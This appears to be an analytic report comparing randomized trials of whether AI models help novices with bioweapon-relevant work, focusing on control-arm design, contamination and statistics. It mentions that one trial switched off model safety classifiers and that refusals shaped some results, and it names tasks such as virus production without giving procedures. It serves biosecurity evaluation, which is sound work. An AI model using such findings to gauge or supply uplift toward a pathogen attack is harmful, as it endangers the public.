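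The cell culture results are the best evidence of uplift. Their p-value would be about 0.1 in a two-sided test, but the treatment arm also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it (p = 0.025). That comparison leaves out people who dropped out, so random assignment gives it less protection against bias.

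The gain in virus production is less certain than it appears. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, and more people in the treatment arm did so. Among those who had, 14 of 53 produced the virus with AI and 9 of 42 without it, a ratio of 1.23 instead of 1.54. The gain also depends on the threshold the researchers chose. After the trial, but before they knew who was in which arm, they cut the required yield to a fifth of the original to match what their own staff could achieve. In the treatment arm, 14 people met the final standard, but only 10 met the milestone meant to mark partial progress, the same number as in the control arm.

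### Pooled results and partial progress

In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. The model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so it uses data from the other tasks to help estimate the effect on a task with few successes. It also accounts for some participants being better than others across all tasks. For a typical task of this kind, it estimates a risk ratio of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

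For the core sequence, the same model estimates a ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio is 0.79. The estimate is above 1 because AI users did better on most of the other tasks. Using those tasks to adjust the estimate is reasonable if AI helps about equally with different kinds of laboratory work, but the cloning results give some reason to doubt that it does.

The interval is compatible with AI lowering the success rate by a quarter or multiplying it by more than 2.5. Hong and colleagues conclude that the average uplift is probably modest and that larger effects are unlikely. The interval's upper end is just below 2.8, the multiplier Anthropic had set as its lower threshold for a trial that includes hands-on work. The comparison is loose because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

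AI users probably also got further through the tasks they did not finish. More AI users than controls reached each procedural step that Hong and colleagues tracked, except the last step of cloning (21 of 22 steps; Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step also counts at every earlier one, so a few extra people getting started can put one arm ahead at every step. A model that accounts for the order of the steps gives an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress. It is unclear how much this would matter to an attacker, since partial progress does not produce a virus.

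### Why the trial lost its power

Active Site based the size of the trial on pilot work. It expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the treatment arm to complete the core sequence, and calculated that about 75 people per arm would give a 90% chance of detecting that gap.

| Task | Control arm, planned | Control arm, observed | Treatment arm, planned | Treatment arm, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
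| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

At the planned rates, about 14 people in the control arm and 31 in the treatment arm would have finished. Because only five people in the control arm finished, the treatment arm would have needed 13 finishers to reach significance, more than two and a half times the control rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that at the observed control rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting one of 3. By the usual formula, detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 250 people per arm, even with the trial's more lenient one-sided test.

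Success rates were low enough to create a floor effect, which makes their ratio much less reliable than their difference. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. The trial therefore rules out the 21.6-point gain it was designed to find, but not a doubling of the success rate, which at this control rate is a gain of less than 7 points.

The shortfall came entirely from cloning and virus production. The control arm's rate for cell culture almost exactly matched the pilot-based plan, yet Hong and colleagues describe it as "much higher at baseline than anticipated". They probably mean higher than biologists would have expected, since the task depends on sterile technique and judging cells by eye, skills people usually learn from a mentor.

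### What the control arm learned from the web

More than half of the control arm learned to keep human cells alive for several generations without a teacher or AI. The median time was about 45 days, compared with 31 in the treatment arm.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people lump together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. The control arm's results for micropipetting and cell culture fit the estimate for manual techniques. But the participants were able students, many of them in biology, with paid time and a stocked laboratory, so someone working alone in worse conditions would probably do less well.

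In exit surveys, both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This ranking may understate AI's value to the treatment arm. Its members could use AI products from three companies, so their votes for AI may have been split among them, while votes for video mostly went to YouTube. The treatment arm also used AI more than any single website.

In the control arm, people who searched YouTube more tended to do better at cell culture. The odds of success were 1.62 times as high for each standard deviation of extra searching (95% interval 0.99 to 2.67), compared with 1.08 times in the treatment arm. A chatbot may have replaced some of what the control arm got from video, but the difference between the two arms is well within the range of chance, and people who search more may be more diligent.

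Every arm had access to video, so the trial cannot show how much YouTube contributed to the control arm's success, or whether AI would have helped more if participants had only had text. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations convey laboratory skills better than written advice does. This is plausible, but testing it would take four arms, one for each combination of video and AI access. The missing comparison matters little for judging the marginal risk of a released model, because a real attacker also has YouTube. It matters more for explaining why the models added so little, and for predicting the effect of models that are better at showing people what to do.

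Between week 2 and week 8 of the trial, participants in the control arm became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped them, while those who had a chatbot became less convinced that it helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the work does not seem to have been harder for either arm.

### Forecasts and reactions

Most forecasters had expected higher completion rates in both arms. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median forecast for completing the core sequence was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, and the people with strong forecasting records were the most accurate, with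 medians of 8% and 16%.

After 65 of the forecasters learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they put the risk at 0.7%. The null result, which came from an underpowered trial, and the hypothetical fivefold gain both moved their estimates less than one might expect, probably because laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles to an attack.

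METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published reflections by one of the trial's researchers. The researcher thinks one of the trial's main benefits was a baseline for what novices can do, which experts had disagreed about. If a later trial found, say, a 15-point uplift, its implications would now be easier to judge. A repeat of the same size would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting an uplift that large if the control rate stayed the same. But the baseline of five successes among 76 people is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 15%, so a later trial would still need its own control arm.

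The same researcher thinks the trial may have underestimated what AI can do in real life. Participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, and 40% never uploaded an image, although photographs could have helped with troubleshooting. However, within the treatment arm, neither the amount of AI use nor the number of images uploaded predicted success at cell culture, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a benefit from heavier use.

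### The 2026 reanalysis of the cloning task

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, suggests that bad advice was part of the problem. It examined the treatment arm's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the cloning task. Before any lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which they could do entirely on a computer.

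The success rate for the hands-on part in the treatment arm may have been as high as 41%, instead of the 21% implied by the original coding. That coding counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having asked for the right pieces. Only 12 completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and four more used the wrong method, which left 29 people who could have succeeded.

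The 41% may overstate the participants' hands-on skill, because people who made the right choices were probably more capable in general. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know whether the others would have failed at the bench even with the right choices. To tell whether wrong advice kept the treatment arm from outperforming the control arm, one would also need the same count for the control arm, in which 14 people completed the task with no help from a model. Hong and colleagues had found that the two arms requested correct materials at similar rates, but they used coding that is now in doubt because of the notebooks.

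Many participants went wrong at a digital step, so the reanalysis also complicates the suggestion in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that AI helps more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the team found, and that the 2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. Forecasters who had seen the 2025 results gave a median prediction that 7% of people with AI would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, but the team's assessment is a better guide to newer models. Better advice on cloning would remove only one obstacle, though, since most participants also failed at virus production.

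METR's researcher wants a trial like this every six months, because four frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, but the researcher thinks skilled staff are a bigger constraint than money, since a team of four had worked on it for more than a year. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for its more capable models.

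## What control participants could use, and how well the bans on AI held

The table shows what the control arms of ten trials could use, in rough order of publication.

| Trial (year published) | Web search | AI in search results | Human help | Excluded sources | Supplied tools or documents | How the ban was enforced | Left unreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, attack plans (2024) | Yes, in English | Not reported | Two teammates | Print, dark web, other languages | Packet with tips on AI assistants | No explicit ban | Whether teams could open a chatbot |
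| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2024) | Yes | Banned by name | None | All generative AI | None mentioned | Threat of disqualification; proctors; experts' phones confiscated | Whether anyone saw the students' screens |
| Meta, hacking (2024) | Yes | Not reported | None during sessions | Language models; the target's name | Attack machine with hacking tools | Proctors on video; terminal transcripts | Any steps against talk between sessions |
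| Meta, attack plans (2024) | Yes | Not reported | One teammate | Not reported | None of the papers the Llama 3 teams had | Not reported | Whether teams could open a chatbot |
| Anthropic, acquisition plans (2025) | "Basic internet resources" | Not reported | Not reported | AI models (stated for the February trial) | "Any software tools", perhaps in both arms | Not reported | Whether the ban covered public chatbots |
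| Los Alamos, laboratory pilot (2025) | Yes | Not reported | An expert, when stuck | AI | Laboratory equipment and supplies | Observation, mainly for safety | Checks on screens; how often the expert helped |
| AISI, protocols (2025) | "The internet alone" | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Number of people, dates, time limit |
| Scale AI and SecureBio (2026) | Yes | Avoided with Google's "Web" tab | Not reported | Language models; some answers posted online | The key paper, for one task | Instructions; logs on the study's own platform | AI use off the platform |
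| Active Site, laboratory (2026) | Yes | Blocked | None; forums read-only | AI, email, messaging, study at home | Laboratory, laptop, phone, AI course | Firewalls on devices and network; exit survey | Survey answers from 7 of 76 |
| Amazon, attack plans (2026) | "Traditional search engine" | Not in the main text | Not in the main text | AI models | Scenario with agent, target and budget | Not in the main text | What "traditional" rules out |

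The table omits the two MIT exercises because they had no control arm, and the phishing experiments because their control participants only received emails. It also omits the hacking studies that followed Meta's.

Every control arm could use the web, but only OpenAI, Active Site, and the Scale AI and SecureBio team published a rule about AI answers in search results. For half of the trials, the main publication describes no enforcement of a ban on AI. Neither secrecy about biology nor the difference between companies and independent bodies can explain these gaps. OpenAI published a fuller control rule in early 2024 than the UK government's institute did almost two years later.

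The rules on human help varied as much as the rules on AI. If the studies had used the same model and task, I would expect the largest uplift at Active Site, which cut off even email, and the smallest at Los Alamos, where participants could ask an expert for help.

### How the web changed during these studies

When RAND's teams wrote their plans in the summer of 2023, a web search mostly returned links. Microsoft had added a chatbot to Bing that February, and in May Google had begun testing AI summaries, called Search Generative Experience, with people who signed up. In May 2024 Google renamed the summaries AI Overviews and began placing them above the ordinary results for users in the United States. That month it also introduced the "Web" tab, which shows only links. By the end of October 2024 the summaries had reached more than 100 countries. In May 2025 Google opened AI Mode, a search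 page that works like a chatbot, to all its American users.

An empty cell in the third column matters little for RAND's 2023 exercise, whose control teams would have had to seek out AI. It matters much more for Anthropic's 2025 trials, because by then a control participant could read an AI answer in Google's search results without knowingly breaking a rule.

AI tools had also appeared inside ordinary websites. The tools that Hong and colleagues blocked for the Active Site trial included Reddit Answers, though participants could still read the rest of Reddit.

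AI-written pages are harder to keep out. In August 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)* warned that parts of the web already looked fairly different from the web of 2023, and that AI-generated pages could influence a control arm. It suggests keeping control participants away from certain search engines or websites. None of the ten trials reports a way to filter out AI-written pages, and a firewall that blocks chatbots doesn't block pages they wrote. These pages probably influence results less than a chatbot would, because they can't answer follow-up questions, but nobody has measured the effect.

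### Four ways to keep AI out

One practitioner pointed out to Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) that a control patient in a drug trial probably can't get hold of the drug. The remark appears in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, another version of their interview paper.

OpenAI threatened to disqualify participants who broke the rules. Such a threat takes almost no effort to make, but it works only if participants expect to be caught and have something to lose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends bonuses for reaching milestones, because real attackers are highly motivated, but it also warns that bonuses tempt people to break the rules. Zhang and colleagues paid most people answering their written questions a flat hourly rate, which removed that temptation but also some of the motivation.

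A proctor can catch accidental AI use as well as cheating. OpenAI's proctor could see the experts' screens, while Meta's proctors were on a video call, where a phone beside the keyboard is easy to miss. Proctoring becomes expensive as studies get longer. At Active Site, watching every screen in the control arm would have meant covering almost 12,000 participant-hours (76 people, 39 sessions, four hours each). Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that researchers must observe participants directly in any laboratory uplift study, for both data and safety, but an observer watching a participant's hands at the bench may not see the screen.

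Participants have to remember to use Google's "Web" tab, and it doesn't stop them from using a chatbot in another browser tab. The Scale AI and SecureBio team also gave each test a code name to make cheating harder, and logged model calls only on its own platform.

Firewalls are the strongest of the four, because they don't depend on anyone's honesty while participants are on the study's devices. Active Site issued laptops and phones, kept the two arms in separate rooms, and recorded which applications and websites people used. Its firewalls covered all the AI tools the team knew of, so a new or obscure one might have got through. The firewalls also had no effect once participants went home, where they spent about 20 hours of every working day for eight weeks. For those hours, Active Site had only a rule against outside study and AI use, and a survey to check whether participants followed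 it.

The practitioners in the interview study suggested two further measures. One is an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to using AI without penalty. This should produce more honest answers than an ordinary survey, although some participants may still be too embarrassed to tell the truth.

Another approach is to monitor the control arm and remove anyone who breaks the rules, but this can bias the result. If it is mainly struggling participants who turn to a chatbot, removing them leaves a stronger control arm, while struggling participants in the treatment arm stay in. Active Site avoided this problem by keeping everyone in its main analysis. Leaving out the four people who admitted using AI changed none of its conclusions.

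### What contamination does to a result

Suppose a share $c$ of the control arm gets the full benefit of AI. Those people succeed at the treatment arm's rate $p_T$, and the others at the true control rate $p_C$. The control arm's measured success rate is then

$$(1-c)\,p_C + c\,p_T$$

and the measured difference between the arms is

$$p_T - \big[(1-c)\,p_C + c\,p_T\big] = (1-c)(p_T - p_C)$$

So if 10% of the control arm cheats, the measured difference is 10% too small.

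In Active Site's survey, 65 of the 76 control participants said they never used AI during the study, two said they used it once, two said they used it in up to a quarter of sessions, and seven gave no answer. If all four users got the full benefit, $c$ is 4/76, or about 5%, and the measured differences are 95% of the true ones. The 13.6-point gain in cell culture would then be 14.4 points. These four used AI only occasionally and almost certainly got much less than the full benefit, so the real correction is smaller.

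The seven control participants who did not answer matter more than the four who admitted using AI. If all seven had also used AI throughout, $c$ would be 14% and the gain in cell culture about 16 points. That would still not explain why the trial missed the result it was designed to find. Active Site had planned for a 21.6-point gain across the three core tasks together, and the upper end of the 95% interval was 6.9 points. About 52 of the 76 control participants would have had to secretly get the full benefit of AI to shrink a 21.6-point gain to 6.9.

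At higher rates, contamination can spoil a study. In the invented example from the start of the report, 20% succeed with only the internet and 45% with the new model. Suppose 30% of the control arm cheats with the new model or something equally good.

| Invented example | No contamination | 30% contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Control arm's success rate | 20% | 27.5% |
| Difference | 25 points | 17.5 points |
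| Risk ratio | 2.25 | 1.64 |
| Participants needed per arm | 54 | 118 |

A study planned with 54 people per arm would now be badly underpowered, and the researchers might not know why.

Contamination also limits the risk ratio. If a fraction $c$ of control participants get the full benefit of the model, the control arm's rate can't fall below $c\,p_T$, where $p_T$ is the treatment arm's rate, so the ratio can't exceed $1/c$. If one control participant in five gets the full benefit, the measured uplift can't be more than fivefold. The same limit applies to ratios of average scores, such as the one Anthropic compared with its upper threshold of 5.

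Most contamination is partial. If a share $c$ of control participants is contaminated and each gets a fraction $f$ of the benefit, the measured difference is multiplied by $1 - cf$. AI answers in search results may therefore be a bigger problem than cheating. If they gave every control participant a fifth of the benefit of a chatbot, they would shrink the measured difference as much as if one participant in five had secretly used the chatbot throughout. An exit survey would probably miss this, because few people would report reading a search result as using AI.

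### What the reporting guidance asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is mainly a standard for reporting how AI models score on sets of test questions. It has 28 criteria for those, and only preliminary guidance on uplift studies, in an appendix based on interviews with people who have run them. The appendix recommends that researchers

- monitor whether participants keep to their assigned conditions, for example by giving them devices with monitoring software,
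- report what they did to prevent rule-breaking and contamination, and
- describe notable cases and how these may have affected the results.

It also covers interference that has nothing to do with cheating. In a shared laboratory, for example, one person's mistake can spoil another's samples.

The appendix recommends that researchers report which models the treatment arm could use, what extra tools came with them, and whether safeguards were on. It doesn't recommend a matching list for the control arm, which is strange because the standard's own template for human baselines on test questions has a space for the tools and resources people were allowed.

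The appendix cites Anthropic's phrase "2023 level online resources" as a way of excluding AI influence from the control arm, although Anthropic seems to count the chatbots of 2023 as part of the baseline. A one-line list of permitted tools would have made clear whether control participants could use those chatbots.

The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted researchers to describe the technology or way of working that the AI replaces, and to choose the control arm to fit the decision the study will inform. They also suggested standard "bundles" of control resources for common settings, so that studies with the same label would have the same control arm. The paper presents these as options, not requirements. One interviewee complained that developers' model reports often made it "very difficult to know what was actually done", even whether participants had a day or a week.

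*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026, is more formal. It sets out five principles and 33 guidelines, worded as requirements and adapted from fields with a longer history of trials, such as medicine and economics. It is partly based on open-science standards for transparency, repeatability and verification. Like the other two documents, it is voluntary.

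I think every published uplift study should report the details needed to fill in a row of the table at the start of this section. This takes a few sentences and gives an attacker no useful information.

### Internet-only or existing-AI control

The argument for an internet-only control is that it shows how much AI as a whole adds, including the help that older models already gave. This baseline also changes less from year to year than one that includes the latest chatbots, though AI answers in search results have reduced that advantage.

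The argument for an existing-AI control is that it matches what an attacker already has, which by 2025 included free chatbots. Gupta and colleagues list internet search, open literature and community forums as examples of publicly available tools, but not chatbots.

An existing-AI control, which lets participants use any public AI, is also much easier to enforce than an internet-only control because it has to exclude only the model under test, not every chatbot. Before release, that model runs on the developer's own servers, so participants can't open it at home.

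Its weakness is that the control arm's tools can change during the study. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed a model refusing more requests after an update that the researchers could not undo. New models can also come out mid-study, as Claude Opus 4 did halfway through the Scale AI and SecureBio study. In that case, though, the model was part of the treatment arm, only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

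Participants' skill with AI also complicates the comparison, and it now affects both arms. Another interviewee, from an AI company, expected little uplift for someone who had never used a chatbot, and possibly much more for the same person six months later. Amazon tried to balance its groups by earlier experience with language models, and Active Site trained everyone before random assignment. A study whose control group uses existing AI would need such measures even more, because a difference in skill between the arms could easily be as large as the difference between the two models.

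I think the existing-AI control is the right one for deciding whether to release a model, and the internet-only control is better for tracking how much AI as a whole has helped attackers. A study with both control arms and a treatment arm would answer both questions. The obstacle is sample size. In the invented example, detecting the 10-point gap between the new model and public AI takes about 376 people per arm.

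It would be cheaper to reuse last year's treatment arm as this year's existing-AI control, with the same tasks, time limits and grading. But people get better at using AI, so last year's participants may not be comparable to this year's.

If public AI helps people at all, a developer that can run only an internet-only control can still treat the result as an upper limit on what the new model adds to public AI. This holds even if control participants break the ban, provided they use public chatbots. The measured uplift would then fall between the results for an internet-only control and an existing-AI control, which are 25 and 10 points in the example. Readers can't tell where in that range it falls unless the study reports how well the ban held.

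## How much of the disagreement the control arms explain

RAND, OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI, Amazon, Los Alamos, Active Site, and the Scale AI and SecureBio team all describe control arms with internet access and no model. Their results range from slightly worse performance with AI to almost five times the odds of success. The type of control arm explains little of the disagreement among the biology trials because it hardly varied. But the teams differed in how strictly they kept AI out of the control arm and in how well their control participants scored, and both affect the measured uplift.

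### The effects on one scale

The table converts each score to a percentage of its scale, with the lowest possible score at 0% and the highest at 100%. Ratios of RAND's raw scores would mean little because its scale starts at 1. Anthropic does not publish its rubric's range, so its rows use an assumed maximum of 100%.

| Trial and outcome | Control arm | Treatment arm | Difference (points) | Ratio |
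|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, viability of attack plans | 31.5% | 28.8% | −2.8 | 0.91 |
| OpenAI, experts' accuracy | Chart only | Chart only | +9.8 | Unknown |
| OpenAI, students' accuracy | Chart only | Chart only | +2.8 | Unknown |
| Anthropic, plans with Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | +38 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic, plans with Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | +17 | 1.7 |
| AISI, feasible protocols | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unknown | Odds ratio 4.7 |
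| Los Alamos, proinsulin confirmed | 40% | 60% | +20 | 1.5 |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, all tasks | 5% | 17% | +12 | 3.4 |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 | 0.92 |
| Active Site, cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 | 1.25 |
| Active Site, three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |

Two trials are missing from this comparison because Meta published no scores for its planning study, and Gupta and colleagues show the differences between the groups in Amazon's trial only in a colour-coded chart.

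Some of the disagreement disappears when the results are compared in percentage points instead of ratios. The Scale AI result (3.4) and Active Site's cell culture result (1.25) look far apart as ratios, but the gains are 12 and 13.6 points. Active Site's ratio is low largely because 55% of its control arm succeeded, so no treatment arm could have exceeded a ratio of 1.8. The ranking also changes, since Scale AI and SecureBio have the largest ratio in the table, but Anthropic's gain with Opus 4 is three times as large in points.

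AISI's odds ratio of 4.7 is not directly comparable with the risk ratio of 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues report. It corresponds to a risk ratio of about 2.7 if 20% of AISI's control arm succeeded, and about 1.6 if 50% did.

How a test is scored can matter as much as the choice between ratios and differences. On the Virology Capabilities Test, all-or-nothing scoring gives a ratio of 5.4 between scores with and without AI. A rough conversion that scores each statement separately gives 55% correct without AI and 77% with it. That ratio is 1.4, the same as Active Site's pooled estimate from the laboratory. But guessing alone would get about half of the true-or-false statements right. Counting only the points above 50%, 5 without AI and 27 with it, brings the ratio back above 5.

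Changing the measure does not reconcile Anthropic's planning trials with RAND's exercise. Opus 4 users did much better than their control group by any of these calculations, while RAND's teams with a model did slightly worse than theirs.

### Similar controls, different results

RAND and OpenAI tested models of about the same age. OpenAI's public version of GPT-4 dated from June 2023, and RAND describes its models as those of summer 2023. On the common scale, OpenAI's experts gained about 10 points and its students about 3, while RAND's teams lost about 3. OpenAI banned AI in the control arms of both its groups, yet the gap between those groups is wider than the gap between its students and RAND's teams. RAND's 95% interval runs from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 10, so it just reaches the experts' gain.

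The two studies' results differ more on their most similar outcomes. OpenAI's questions were mostly technical, so the closest RAND outcome is biological feasibility. On that measure, RAND's teams with a model scored about 9 points lower than the internet-only teams. With eight teams with a model and four without, that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.37).

The control arms can't explain why RAND's estimated effect was negative. Mouton and colleagues don't make clear whether any internet-only teams used a chatbot. If some did, that would have shrunk the gap between the arms but not reversed it, because a control participant who gets the full benefit of AI only catches up with the treatment arm.

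The Scale AI and Active Site trials make a better comparison. Both ran in 2025, kept AI summaries out of the control arm's search results, and gave the treatment arm Gemini 2.5, o3, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. In the Scale AI trial, Zhang and colleagues' odds ratio implies a risk ratio of about 3.6 (95% interval 2.4 to 5.3). In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues estimate a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical laboratory task (0.74 to 2.62). The first is about 2.5 times the second, with an interval from 1.2 to 5.3 if the two estimates are treated as independent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

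Most differences between these two control arms should have led the Active Site trial to measure more uplift than the Scale AI trial, but it measured less. Measured uplift shrinks when control participants use AI despite a ban, and the Scale AI trial had the weaker ban. Active Site's limits on contacting other people should also have raised its uplift.

The remaining possibility is that control participants used AI at home. Suppose that AI multiplies success by 3.6 in the laboratory, and that all 11 control participants who either admitted using AI or skipped the question got its full benefit. The trial would then have measured a ratio of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, where a fall from 4 to 2 counts the same as a fall from 2 to 1, this explains about a third of the gap between 3.6 and 1.42. If only the four who admitted occasional use had used AI, and each got a quarter of the benefit, it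 explains less than 5%. To bring the ratio down to 1.42, about 59% of the control arm would have had to use AI and get its full benefit.

Amazon's and Anthropic's planning trials also resemble each other. In both, people without a biology degree wrote plans over a day or two, and the control group had web search. In Anthropic's trial, Opus 4 users scored 2.5 times as high as the control group, while Amazon's trial, published a year later, found no material uplift in biology. Amazon's strict decision rule doesn't explain the difference, since it required a gain of a tenth of the scale and the gain in Anthropic's trial was nearly four times that.

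The model and the task are more likely reasons for the disagreement than the control arms. Amazon's experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the biological cases, compared with 69% in chemistry, so the model may have been weak in biology. Amazon also told participants which agent and target to plan for, which left less for a model to contribute. Anthropic does not say whether it did the same. Amazon used the same kind of control in all four domains, so the control arm cannot explain why Amazon found material uplift only in the radiological domain.

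### One AI arm, different comparisons

When the treatment arm stays the same, the arithmetic of changing the control is simple. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the ratios of one treatment arm to control arms that score $C_1$ and $C_2$, then

$$\frac{R_1}{R_2} = \frac{C_2}{C_1}$$

The ratio of the AI result to the control result changes by exactly as much as the two controls differ. In Heiding and colleagues' 2024 phishing experiment, the same AI-written emails scored 4.67 times the generic control and 0.99 times the expert one, a 4.7-fold change. In their 2023 experiment, switching controls changed the ratio 3.6-fold. In the German university's trial, it changed the ratio 4.9-fold, using the human-written generic email and only recipients with public information.

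None of the biology trials includes a second control of this kind, but OpenAI's charts allow a partial comparison. On two of the study's five tasks, students with GPT-4 scored higher than students without it, but about the same as experts with only the internet.

The long virology task shows how much one good document can help people without AI. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI gave both arms the key paper, and the ratio was 0.92, compared with an average of 3.4 across all tasks. The control arm also kept a higher cumulative score throughout the task, and the treatment arm's performance slipped slightly over time. The paper probably doesn't account for all of the 3.7-fold difference, because the task also differed from the others in its scoring and its participants.

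### What else could explain the gaps

A few studies changed one thing and kept most of the rest the same, so their results show how much each change affected the ratio.

| What changed | Where | Ratio | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control email, generic to expert | Phishing, 2024 | 4.67 to 0.99 | 4.7-fold |
| Model, Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, shared control group | 1.70 to 2.53 | 1.5-fold |
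| Grading, old rubric to new | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 to 1.53 | 1.4-fold |
| Test, human pathogens to virology | Scale AI and SecureBio, same cohort | 4.0 to 5.4 | 1.4-fold |

The last three changes are each modest, but multiplied together they come to almost threefold, more than the 2.5-fold gap between the Scale AI and Active Site trials. Although all of these figures are quite noisy, they show that ordinary design choices could produce a disagreement of this size even with identical control arms.

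**Model generation** is the explanation with the best direct evidence. If Anthropic's ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, Opus 4 users scored 21 points higher than Sonnet 4 users, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 33. The regraded multiplier is also higher for Opus 4 than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so better models probably explain much of the difference between the null results of 2023 and the gains of 2025. They can't explain why two trials with the same models disagreed in 2025. The model's effect on RAND's result is harder to assess because RAND did not name its models, although Gupta and colleagues describe the study as a test of GPT-4.

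Refusals clearly mattered for RAND's LLM A teams and in Anthropic's trial with 24 novices. OpenAI's evidence is weaker because it depends on how refusals are counted. A keyword search found far more refusals among students than among experts, which fits the experts' larger gain. But GPT-4's classification of the responses found a much narrower gap, with refusals or errors in 28 from students and 17 from experts. Refusals also don't explain the 2025 disagreement between Active Site and Scale AI. Active Site switched off the safety classifiers and found little uplift, while the Scale AI participants used models with safeguards and gained a lot.

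Written answers and laboratory results differ more consistently. Every ratio above 2 in the first table comes from written or computer-based work. Novices can paste a test question into a chatbot, and they seem to have done roughly that on the pathogen test, where they scored almost the same with AI as the models did alone. In the laboratory, someone whose cultured cells are dying has to notice the problem and describe it before a chatbot can help. Hong and colleagues also point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical terms and can tell when an answer is wrong, which novices often can't.

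Manual skill explains only part of the difference between test and laboratory results. Choosing the DNA fragments for Active Site's cloning task was done on paper, and AI users submitted their first requests sooner, yet many of them still chose the wrong fragments. Some of the difference may come from tests using well-posed questions while laboratory work starts from vague ones.

A control arm can achieve more with more time, and Active Site has the clearest data on this. For micropipetting, half of the AI users succeeded within about 2 days and half of the control arm within about 3, a statistically significant difference in a one-sided test. AI users also needed a median of 5 attempts, compared with 8 for the control arm. By the end of eight weeks, 82% of AI users and 78% of the control arm had succeeded, so a trial that stopped on the third day would have reported a larger effect on the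 success rate.

Anthropic's control groups also suggest that more time raises scores, since the group given four days for a virology protocol scored about a quarter higher than the group given two. But Scale AI's control participants hardly improved over the hours they had. They were offered no bonus, whereas Active Site paid one for completing the study, so motivation may have mattered as much as time.

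OpenAI suggested that testing individuals, rather than teams as RAND did, might also have mattered. There is almost no evidence either way. RAND's exercise and Meta's planning study both used teams and found no significant gain, but they also tested older models, and none of these trials varied team size. Results varied widely among RAND's three teams with the same model and scenario, which suggests that teams may add noise.

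Scoring can favour either arm. Zhang and colleagues found that participants with AI wrote answers about 38 words longer, and slightly less clear, than the control arm's. A grader who rewards detail would give those answers extra credit, which may have inflated OpenAI's completeness scores. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem.

Whether a trial measures single steps or a whole chain matters more. When Active Site planned its trial, it expected AI to raise success on the three core tasks by factors of 1.1, 1.5 and 1.5, and success at completing all three by a factor of 2.15. Modest gains at each step compound, so a trial that reports only the whole chain will show a larger ratio than one that reports the steps, provided enough people finish.

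Small samples scatter results but do not push them in one direction. The interval for Opus 4's multiplier runs from about 1.7 to 3.7 and Active Site's from 0.74 to 2.62, so a true ratio of 2 would fit both trials. The Los Alamos result, with five people per arm, is consistent with nearly any effect. Chance could explain most of the apparent conflict between RAND and OpenAI. It explains the difference between the Scale AI and Active Site trials less well, because their intervals barely overlap.

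### Hacking

Few cyber studies have a human control arm, and those that do disagree less than their summaries suggest. Meta's novices completed 26% of the attack phases in the hour without the model and 31% in the hour with it. In RAND's later trial, the completion rate for the easiest attack was 18 points higher for novices with AI. Neither result was statistically significant, and Meta measured completed phases while RAND measured completed attacks.

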